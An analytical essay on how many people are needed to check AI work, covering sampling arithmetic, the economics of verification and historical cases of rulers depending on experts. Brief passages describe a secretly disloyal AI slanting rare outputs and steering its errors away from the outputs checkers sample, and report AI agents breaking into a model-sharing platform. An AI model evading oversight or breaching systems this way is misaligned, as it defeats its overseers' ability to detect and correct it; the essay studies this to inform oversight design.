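A government doesn't have to look at every AI output to find out how often its AI is wrong. Suppose a tax ministry uses AI to assess 50 million tax returns a year. It picks some at random and has checkers go through them. If the AI gets a share p of all returns wrong, the chance of finding no error among n returns is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is just under 5%. So if the checkers find no errors in 300 returns, the ministry can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The total number of returns isn't in the formula, so 300 checks would also be enough for 50 billion returns.

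For small error rates, the ministry needs about 3/p checks. The table assumes that each check takes an hour and that a person works 1,760 hours a year:

| Error rate to rule out | Random checks, all clean | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 17 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 170 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,700 |

Two people could do the checking in the first three rows in about ten years. The last row would occupy 1,700 people for one year, enough to fill a large office but a tiny part of a national workforce.

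A ministry would need a separate sample for each kind of work, because an AI that is good at tax returns may be bad at customs forms. It would also need new samples whenever it changed the model. At 300 checks per sample, a government with 1,000 kinds of AI work and a new model every three months would need 1,000 × 4 × 300 = 1.2 million checks a year to keep each error rate below 1%. About 700 people could do this.

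An error rate below 1% could still mean up to 500,000 wrong tax assessments. The ministry might therefore care more about the total damage. After n clean checks of N outputs, as many as 3N/n could be wrong. If each error costs h and each check costs c, the ministry can minimise the sum of the possible damage and the cost of checking,

3hN/n + cn

by choosing n = √(3hN/c). With 50 million returns, $1,000 per error and $100 per check, that comes to about 39,000 checks, or 22 full-time checkers. If the number of returns grew a hundredfold, the ministry would want only ten times as many checkers, because n grows with the square root of N. Taxpayers would also do some of the work for free by complaining when the AI charged them too much, although few would report the opposite mistake.

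### Errors that don't fall at random

These figures assume that errors are spread randomly and that the checkers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, the ministry needs twice as many checks.

A secretly disloyal AI would choose which errors to make. If it slants one procurement ranking in 10,000, a random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including a slanted one. If it can tell which rankings the checkers will see, the chance is zero. Other errors appear only in certain conditions. An air-defence system may work perfectly in peacetime and fail on the first day of a war, when every copy encounters the same unfamiliar jamming at once. Three million peacetime checks that found no errors wouldn't rule this out, so the estimate of 1,700 working years can be far too low.

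This estimate can also be far too high. If only one output in 100 could cause a disaster, and engineers know which ones, they can ignore the rest. A disaster rate of one in a million overall is then one in 10,000 among the outputs that could cause one, and ruling it out takes 30,000 checks, or 17 years of work for one person. Engineers might also do better by attacking the system than by sampling its ordinary work, and attacking it takes a few very good people.

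Some AI outputs matter too much to check only a sample. A ruler would want experts to examine every proposed treaty and invasion plan, but he gets few of these. Even if 20 experts spent a month on each of 50 such decisions a year, he would need fewer than 100 experts. Checking would employ a very large number of people only where AI produced an enormous volume of work and any piece of it could be disastrous. Changes to the software that runs a power grid might be an example, though machine-checked proofs could do part of that checking.

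### Ten thousand false alarms

One reviewer per million people could handle one surveillance scan a year. Anastasopoulos and Lian's 99% accurate system flags about 10,000 innocent people in every million. If a reviewer can clear each of them in ten minutes, the job takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly one working year.

The number depends heavily on how often the ruler scans and how carefully he wants each case reviewed:

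| Scans | Ten minutes per alarm | Eight hours per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1 reviewer per million people | 45 |
| Once a month | 11 | 550 |
| Every day | 350 | 17,000 |

In the bottom right corner of the table, 1.7% of the population would work on reviewing alarms. That figure is unrealistic, because it assumes that the system flags 10,000 new cases every day, when it would mostly flag the same people again. An accuracy of 99.9% would cut every number in the table by a factor of ten. For comparison, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees in 1989 for a population of around 16 million, or some 5,500 per million. A ruler who replaced such a force with AI and a few hundred reviewers per million people would need far fewer staff.

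### Three cases from 2026

AI developers already have to decide how many people should check advanced AI and the work it does. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners don't recheck every loan, and six people could read only a tiny fraction of what Anthropic's models write.

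The second number is vaguer, but secrecy rather than workload keeps it low. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses their models had found in widely used cryptography. In early December, the National Security Agency then asked them to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) attributes this to The New York Times. The companies announced no pause, but they did restrict access to the findings. A ruler might treat his own most sensitive questions the same way. Every additional checker who sees war plans could leak them, so he may prefer overworking ten checkers to hiring a hundred.

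Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is good evidence that people remain involved in a lot of AI work, though some of that involvement may not be checking, since steering includes deciding what to build. The figure also doesn't show how many people are needed, because it counts changes. If each engineer went from handling 10 changes a week to 100, people could still take part in 88% of them while the company needed a tenth as many engineers for the same amount of work.

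### If checking is the last human job

This arithmetic assumes that the value of a check stays fixed. An economist might object that if AI made everything else cheap and only people could check, checking might become so valuable that everyone would want to do it.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, provides a way to think about this. In his model, either people or computing power can do any kind of work, and replacing one unit of a person's work takes α units of computing power. He calls work a *bottleneck* if holding the amount of it fixed would either stop output from growing indefinitely or make the work's value rise without limit. His examples include energy production, logistics and national security. Work is *supplementary* if output can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of it and its value stays bounded. He suggests hospitality, literature and the work of judges as examples.

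Restrepo proves that as computing power grows without limit, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. People can still do some of it, and they may have some supplementary work to themselves. But employers won't pay a person more than the value of what the computing power needed to do the same work could produce, because above that wage they would use a machine. Output keeps growing with computing power while wages stop at this ceiling, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

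Restrepo's estimates of computing power show how far labour's share of income could fall. At the low end, a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, so 8 billion people would perform 8 × 10²⁵. All the world's computers can now perform about 10²¹. If they reached 10²⁸, labour's share could be at most 0.8%. Workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI, provided that computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. But Restrepo argues that the economy would hardly be affected if they stopped working.

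If only people could check AI, α would be infinite for checking and the ceiling on wages would disappear. The effect on checkers' jobs and pay would then depend on whether checking is supplementary work or a bottleneck. It is supplementary if a ruler only needs to know that the error rate is below 1%, because that takes 300 checks however much AI produces. The ruler couldn't do without checkers but would never need more of them. If a ruler wants to limit the total damage from errors, each further check becomes more valuable as output grows. Checking is then a bottleneck, and checkers' pay would rise without limit if their number stayed the same.

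This second case is the strongest economic argument for premise 4, because rising pay would draw in everyone able to do the job. The number of people able to do it depends on how easy it is to learn. If a former truck driver can become a competent checker in a year, checking could employ a large part of the population. If it takes rare talent and ten years of training, a few people would become very rich. The ruler would also have a growing incentive to find a machine that could do the checking. Restrepo shows that when the last task in an occupation becomes automatable in an economy with plenty of computing power, its wages drop suddenly to the cost of the machine.

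### When the machine asks for help

Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, model a more ordinary arrangement, in which AI systems attempt problems and ask a person when they get stuck. Each question takes a share c of the person's time. If the AI can solve a share F of problems alone, one person can support

1 / (c(1 − F))

machines. With c at 0.1, that is 100 machines if the AI solves 90% of problems, 1,000 if it solves 99% and 10,000 if it solves 99.9%. A ruler with a fixed amount of work would therefore need a tenth as many people each time his AI cut its failures by a factor of ten.

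Pay depends on something else, namely how often the person can actually help:

wage = (1/c) × (chance that help is useful when the machine asks)

Better AI can raise wages or lower them. Suppose that placing a radar takes both physics and knowledge of the site, and that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. The AI can handle 90% of the physics and 40% of the site questions, so it succeeds alone 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the time. An engineer can handle 50% of the physics and 80% of the site questions. If the AI's physics can be combined with the engineer's knowledge of the site, the two together succeed 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time.

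| The AI | Gets stuck | Engineer's help is useful |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 64% | 56% |
| Masters all the physics | 60% | 67% |
| Handles 60% of site questions | 46% | 39% |

An engineer who checks an AI's work earns more when the AI improves at what it already does best, because it stops sending her questions she couldn't have answered. Her wage falls if the AI improves at what she does best, since it then no longer needs her help. Ide and Talamàs show that this fall depends on whether people and AI can combine partial solutions. If one of them has to solve the whole problem, progress in the AI's weak area can raise wages, as long as the AI is far enough ahead in its strong one. When the engineer tells the AI about a hill and lets it recalculate the range, they are combining partial solutions, so progress in the AI's weak area would probably lower her wage.

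The model assumes that everyone finds work, so it can't show how many jobs there would be. It also assumes that machines can tell when they are stuck, which matters more for the verification argument because a checker's hardest task is to find errors that the AI hasn't noticed or is hiding. A small staff could deal with an AI's doubtful outputs if it reliably flagged them, but otherwise people have to search for the errors. Narayanan's keynote lists an agent's ability to tell whether it did a task correctly as one part of reliability, and reports that reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose sharply. So for now, AI probably needs more checkers than its accuracy alone would suggest.

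### Talent that nobody can spot early

The best case for large numbers holds even if few checkers are needed, as long as nobody can tell early which children will be good at checking.

Suppose a ruler wants 1,000 checkers and only one person in 1,000 has the ability. If checkers serve for about 35 years, he has to replace roughly 30 a year. If his schools find 80% of the able children and a quarter of those want the job, he needs 30 / (0.001 × 0.8 × 0.25) = 150,000 children in each year group. A country of 50 million people might have 500,000. For 4,000 checkers, he would need 600,000 in each year group, which is more than the country has.

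He doesn't have to give all of them an advanced education, though. He can test them and continue with the best. The next table shows what share of children he would have to keep in training to retain 80% of the most able one in 1,000. It assumes that test scores and adult ability both follow a bell curve:

| Correlation between the test and adult ability | Children to keep in training |
|---|---|
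| 0.3 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% |

If a test at age six correlates at 0.3 with later ability and a test at sixteen correlates at 0.7, the ruler has good reason to teach nearly half of all children until they are sixteen, but only a few after that. The shortage of experienced juniors strengthens this argument a little, because a ruler who can no longer watch people at work has to judge them by how they do at school. AI could weaken the argument by predicting ability better or earlier.

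A ruler can also draw on a broad pool of talent without paying to educate it. Imperial China chose its officials through examinations open to most men, but families and clans paid for much of the schooling because official posts were so valuable. Gulf monarchies recruit many of their engineers abroad. A small state or a company could recruit checkers the same way and leave others to pay for finding talent, as long as it trusted foreigners with the work. Educating checkers is also slow. A six-year-old who starts school today would be ready for the work in about twenty years, and by then the autocrat who funded the schooling may be dead or AI may be able to do the checking.

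Cheap AI tutors would make broad schooling more affordable, so even a small chance of finding talent might justify it. But a school that runs on AI tutors needs few teachers. The talent argument gives rulers a reason to teach children, which matters, but no reason to employ the adults whom the tests reject, so it falls well short of showing that most people would keep their economic value.

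## Whether the people who check gain power, and for whom

Even a ruler who needs only a thousand checkers might have to treat them well, because a small group can be powerful if nobody else can do its job. Premise 5 of the verification argument is that checkers have bargaining power because the ruler needs them, and that this power also protects everyone else. Rulers have often depended on skilled people, so we can test both claims against many historical cases.

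### Being needed and being able to bargain

A ruler who needs people's work can pay them for it or force them to do it. After the Black Death killed a third or more of England's population, labourers' wages rose despite parliament's cap, because landlords competed for the remaining workers. Labour was also scarce in Russia in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but the state tied peasants there to the land, so they could not leave as easily as English workers could. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarcity was itself a motive for serfdom, since free peasants could have moved to empty land or to a landlord who paid more.

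A checker's power therefore depends on whether she can leave, and also on how easily the ruler can replace her and whether she can act together with other checkers. A standard formula from bargaining theory, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, shows how these things interact. If she and the ruler split the gain from a deal equally, she gets

w = u + ½(V − r − u)

where V is what her work is worth to the ruler, r is what he would get without her, and u is what she would have if they made no deal. Suppose that the engineer who checks the radar bids saves the ministry $10 million a year (all figures are in millions of dollars):

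| Her situation | r | u | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can do the job | 0 | 0.1 | 5.05 |
| Someone else can do it almost as well | 9.8 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| The same, but another employer wants her | 9.8 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| The same, but the ruler can send her to a labour camp | 9.8 | −0.3 | −0.05 |

In the last row, u is negative because she would give up $300,000 a year to stay out of the camp. She would accept a job slightly worse than being free with no income.

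A ruler could also replace an individual checker with a second AI. Checkers who bargained as a single body, as in Mohseni's model, would be much harder to replace. A thousand graduates of one academy could organise to do this more easily than a million scattered workers, but the ruler could also watch them more easily.

### Why a ruler may prefer a worse checker

Excellent checkers are also well placed to betray an autocrat. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models this problem for ministers. Gehlbach describes it as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a vizier, or chief minister, must decide whether to side with the dictator's enemies, and a more competent vizier is better able to judge whether they will win.

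Suppose a dictator's vizier values his post at 6 and joining a successful plot at 10. If he joins a plot that fails, he is killed, which counts as 0. Half of all plots would succeed with his help. A vizier who can't tell which plots will succeed expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 from joining one, so he stays loyal. A vizier who can tell joins the half that will succeed. The dictator could offer him more than 10 to stay, but the vizier would have to trust him to keep paying once the danger had passed. Harsher punishments don't help much, because a traitor who wins never faces them. Egorov and Sonin concluded that dictators, especially weak ones, choose mediocre subordinates who are loyal.

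A checker's knowledge is dangerous in a similar way. An engineer who has inspected the army's AI may know whether it would defend the ruler in a coup, which is what a plotting general most wants to find out. She can also lie to the ruler about what she found. Her skill at exposing false reports helps her write a convincing one, and the ruler hired her because he can't tell true reports from false ones himself. She might approve an AI that secretly obeys the general, or say that a loyal one is disloyal so that the ruler switches it off.

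*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) adds the subordinate's prospects elsewhere. In its model, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival, and also does a job where competence matters, such as running economic policy. A competent subordinate has less to fear from the dictator's fall because other employers would want him, so he has less reason to be loyal. This complicates premise 5, because an outside offer raises the engineer's pay in the table above but also gives an autocrat a reason to hire someone less competent.

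In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, the problem is self-reinforcing. Repression reduces the threat to a ruler but makes losing power more dangerous for him. He then puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence, and makes worse decisions.

The trade-off is probably milder for checkers than for ministers. Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a model in which the dictator's right-hand man can try to take his place, but few engineers could do that without military support. A ruler can also have two teams inspect the same AI without telling either about the other. This protects him from a lone traitor and makes each team easier to replace.

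### Stalin's physicists and geneticists

In August 1948, with Stalin's personal backing, Lysenko got Soviet agricultural scientists to condemn genetics. Thousands of biologists lost their jobs. The country's most famous plant geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, had already died in prison in 1943.

Officials then planned a similar conference to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics, but they cancelled it in March 1949, shortly before it was due to open. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway tells a story that may explain why. Igor Kurchatov, who led the scientific work on the Soviet atomic bomb, told the project's political chief, Lavrentiy Beria, that rejecting these theories would mean giving up the bomb. Stalin told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, adding that "we can always shoot them later". The story is second-hand, so nobody can be sure that it explains the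 cancellation.

The Soviet Union needed good crop science at least as badly as it needed physics. A famine had killed a million people or more in 1946 and 1947. But the hungry were mostly peasants, who couldn't remove Stalin, while an American attack could have destroyed his government. Physics was also easier for him to check. A bomb either explodes or doesn't, but a new method of growing wheat takes several seasons to test, and frightened farm managers could report good harvests whatever happened. As a second check, Beria could compare the physicists' work with details of the American bomb that Soviet spies had obtained.

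The physicists gained safety and comfort. After the first successful test in August 1949, the leading ones received cars, country houses and free education for their children. They had much less freedom. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the most eminent, objected to working under Beria and asked to leave the project. He lost his institute in 1946 and spent years in semi-isolation at his country house, though Stalin didn't have him arrested. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1961 not to resume nuclear tests. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues and resumed them.

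Their protection did reach some other scientists. Kapitsa persuaded the government to release the physicist Lev Landau from prison in 1939, before the bomb project began. In 1955, after Stalin's death, leading physicists supported a protest by hundreds of scientists against Lysenko, and Kurchatov later gave geneticists a place to work in his institute. In 1964 Sakharov helped persuade the Academy of Sciences to deny full membership to one of Lysenko's allies.

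It hardly reached anyone else. Prisoners built much of Arzamas-16, the closed town where Sakharov designed weapons, and in his memoirs he describes seeing them march to work under guard. The scientists had no power to stop the government from working these prisoners to death.

### Engineers in prison

Some Soviet engineers worked as prisoners. In the late 1930s the secret police began to gather arrested specialists in prison design bureaus, known as sharashkas. Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer, developed the Tu-2 bomber in one of them. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, joined him there after nearly dying in the Kolyma labour camps. The prisoners ate well by camp standards, and success could earn them their release. Tupolev was freed in 1941, after the bomber had flown, and Korolev in 1944.

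They fit the last row of the table. The state badly needed them, but they couldn't leave or strike, and the alternative to designing aircraft was a camp. They had a little influence over who joined them. According to Tupolev's colleague Leonid Kerber, the police asked Tupolev to list the specialists he needed, and he named only people he believed were already prisoners because he feared the police would arrest anyone on the list who was still free. Some of the people he named may have survived because he listed them.

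A ruler could try to lock up his AI checkers too, but prisoners' checks are harder to trust than their designs. Test pilots soon find out whether a bomber designed by prisoners flies. But if a prisoner reports that an AI is loyal, he may only be saying what he thinks will get him released.

### Specialists from abroad

Oil states have often hired specialists from other countries. In the 1950s, the American engineers and managers who ran Saudi Arabia's oil industry lived in a comfortable compound at Dhahran, while their Saudi labourers lived in far worse housing. The engineers' scarcity did little for the Saudi workers, who won some concessions from the company by acting together when most of them went on strike in 1953. The king banned strikes after more unrest in 1956.

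Scarce skills didn't protect foreigners either. About 400,000 Palestinians lived in Kuwait before Iraq invaded it in 1990, and many worked as teachers, engineers and civil servants. The Palestinian leadership sided with Iraq, and after the war Kuwait forced out most of the Palestinians who had stayed and kept out most of those who had fled. Their loss disrupted schools and offices, but Kuwait could afford to recruit replacements elsewhere.

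Foreign checkers appeal to an autocrat because they have few local allies to plot with. But they may be a poor choice if he fears that his AI serves a foreign company or government, since they might serve the same one.

### Welfare without a need for workers

If rulers' need for experts rarely protects the wider population, something else must explain why some oil states treat their people well. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when autocrats who would rule for decades took power, and both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014.

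In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the oil money. Child mortality includes infant deaths, so the 2010 gap would be at least this large if both figures covered the same ages.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference mainly to political threats. Oil began to enrich Oman in the 1960s, but Sultan Said spent 75% of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because "you educated the people". Meanwhile, a left-wing rebellion that began in the southern region of Dhofar expanded its aim to overthrowing the whole regime, and a second group started attacks in the north. In July 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British help.

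Qaboos believed that development would help prevent a revolution. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. He also kept building up the army, which still received 45% of spending in 1975 and defeated the rebels by 1976. The state kept providing good public services long after the rebellion ended.

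The case of Oman isn't enough to settle the matter, because British advisers had great influence there. Eibl and Hertog therefore compared countries around the world before and after they faced an organised movement with mass support that wanted to change the regime. In oil-rich countries, secondary school enrolment in the 15 years after such a threat emerged was 15 percentage points higher than in similar countries without one. Access to health care and education also became more equal. They found no consistent improvement in countries without oil, whose governments have to choose between funding soldiers and funding schools, or in countries where the rebels wanted to secede. The effect also seems limited to left-wing movements, which tend to demand redistribution. These threats didn't arise at random, and few countries faced them, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

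This result is encouraging for people whose labour nobody needs. A ruler living on AI income might pay for schools and hospitals because he fears a revolt, even if none of the pupils ever becomes a checker. AI income could make this spending affordable, as oil income did. But AI could also make the spending unnecessary, if surveillance finds organisers early and machines can put down a revolt. Repression increased after every kind of threat that Eibl and Hertog studied, so rulers used welfare alongside force, not instead of it. Welfare also didn't give people political power; Omanis got schools and clinics but still couldn't vote out the sultan.

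### Keeping dissent inside a small group

An autocrat who wants honest checks has to let someone contradict him, and he would like to give only the checkers that freedom. Governments can do this to some extent. Reporters at China's state news agency, Xinhua, have long written confidential reports for officials that include facts public newspapers can't print. Soviet nuclear scientists could argue about physics quite freely inside their closed towns.

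Such arrangements work best when the truth doesn't embarrass the ruler. In July 1959 the Chinese defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the Great Leap Forward, the crash programme of industry and collective farming that was causing a famine. Peng had no wish to overthrow him, but Mao treated the letter as an attack, removed Peng from office and began a campaign against others who had doubts. Officials became even less willing to report hunger, and tens of millions of people died in the famine.

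Someone who checks AI advice on policy, such as whether to sign a treaty, may have to tell the ruler that he wants the wrong things, while someone who checks a radar's range only has to contradict a machine. Checking policy advice therefore needs a freedom that is much harder to confine. The case for human checkers is also strongest for this kind of advice.

People who get used to arguing about evidence in their own subject may go on to question other things. Four years after his speech against Lysenko's ally, Sakharov published an essay abroad that called for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West. The government took him off secret work, and in 1980 it exiled him to Gorky. His example inspired other dissidents, but he had worked on nuclear weapons for twenty years before the essay appeared, and an autocrat might consider that work worth the later dissent.

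### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Companies also have to decide how freely their checkers may speak. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni studied how to monitor AI models through their written reasoning, and both had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Wang helped lead work on the safety case for new models.

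The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives both sides' accounts. On 1 September the news site The Information reported on the design of OpenAI's latest model, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher helping METR with its own investigation of the break-in. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

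OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders say that the investigation also found a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter, but they don't say what it was. They add that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that staff debate safety there every day. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

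The three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sending it to him. Korbak says talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked it to remove that access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

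Outsiders can't tell from this whether OpenAI or the researchers are right, but either way the researchers' rare skills didn't protect their jobs. If OpenAI is right, it faced a version of the vizier problem, because the access and outside contacts that make someone a good checker also let her give secrets away. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished them for checking.

The dismissals may also have affected staff who kept their jobs. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that if people can suddenly be dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside organisations. Staff who are unsure of the rules may stay silent even when the company would want to hear from them.

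Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that employees have influence because the companies fear losing them and struggling to recruit others. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, where in November 2023 more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He returned within days. The employees could act together and had another employer to go to. They used this power on behalf of their boss and a company in which many of them owned valuable shares.

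Employees have found it harder to unite over safety. Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes her guess that the signers made up 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading AI companies. They included 394 OpenAI employees, but signing a petition is much easier than threatening to resign.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its safety work. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information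 or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements do, however, write down some of the rules that the three researchers say were missing.

### The people who carry out orders

A ruler with advanced AI may still need enforcers as well as checkers. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026), Jie (Jason) Lian argues that seeing what people do is different from making them obey. A camera can identify a protester, but someone still has to arrest her, and enforcers can shirk, disobey or change sides. Better surveillance may even give them more to do. Anastasopoulos and Lian's scanning system, for example, would send police to the homes of about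 10,000 innocent people in every million.

Soldiers and police have more leverage over a ruler than checkers do, because the ruler feels their refusal at once. In August 2024 Bangladesh's army declined to fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India. If the checkers in a ministry refuse to work, the AI keeps running, and the ruler may not suffer for months, if ever. Soldiers and police also come from a much larger part of the population than checkers would, so they are more likely to have relatives in a crowd they are ordered to suppress.

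But enforcers may be easier to replace in the long run. If drones and robots can patrol streets and make arrests, the ruler will mainly worry about whether the machines will obey him, and he will need checkers to find out. If the checkers do this well, he could dismiss his soldiers with confidence. Their work could then weaken the protection that soldiers now give everyone else, which is the opposite of what premise 5 predicts. A checker who understood this could refuse to certify the machines, but she would take a great risk, and a colleague might certify them instead.

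### When voters, courts and auditors need checkers too

Under an elected government, other groups also need people who can check AI. Opposition parties want to know whether the government's AI misjudged a treaty, courts need expert witnesses, auditors examine the government's contracts, and newspapers look for scandals. A checker whom a minister dismisses can take her skills to one of them. This option raises u in the bargaining formula, and she can take it without becoming a traitor because working for the opposition is legal. Citizens also benefit. An autocrat can keep a report on his AI's errors secret, but once an auditor publishes one, citizens can use it to decide how to vote or whether to sue.

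The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how people who check a government's work can gain power, and how slowly. The tax authority, which used an algorithm to choose applications for closer inspection, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay large sums. In 2017 one of its legal experts, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors didn't act on it. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament kept investigating, the memo came out in 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. Palmen later joined a new government as the minister responsible for compensation. Her expertise had given her almost no power inside the tax authority, and she gained influence because other people could use what she knew.

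These protections are weaker for secret systems. A checker who inspects military AI can't take her findings to a newspaper without breaking the law, and there may be only one buyer for her skills. Outside evaluators of commercial AI also depend on the companies for access, unless a law or a court grants it.

Experts in a democracy can use their power against other people's interests too. In July 1962, when Saskatchewan, Canada, introduced public health insurance for everyone, most of the province's doctors closed their practices for about three weeks to stop it. The doctors were well organised and hard to replace, and many could have moved to another province or to the United States. The government brought in doctors from Britain and elsewhere, and the plan survived after both sides made concessions. If the people who check a government's AI went on strike over their own pay or privileges,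 the government might find it harder to replace them, because newcomers would need years of training and access to its secrets.
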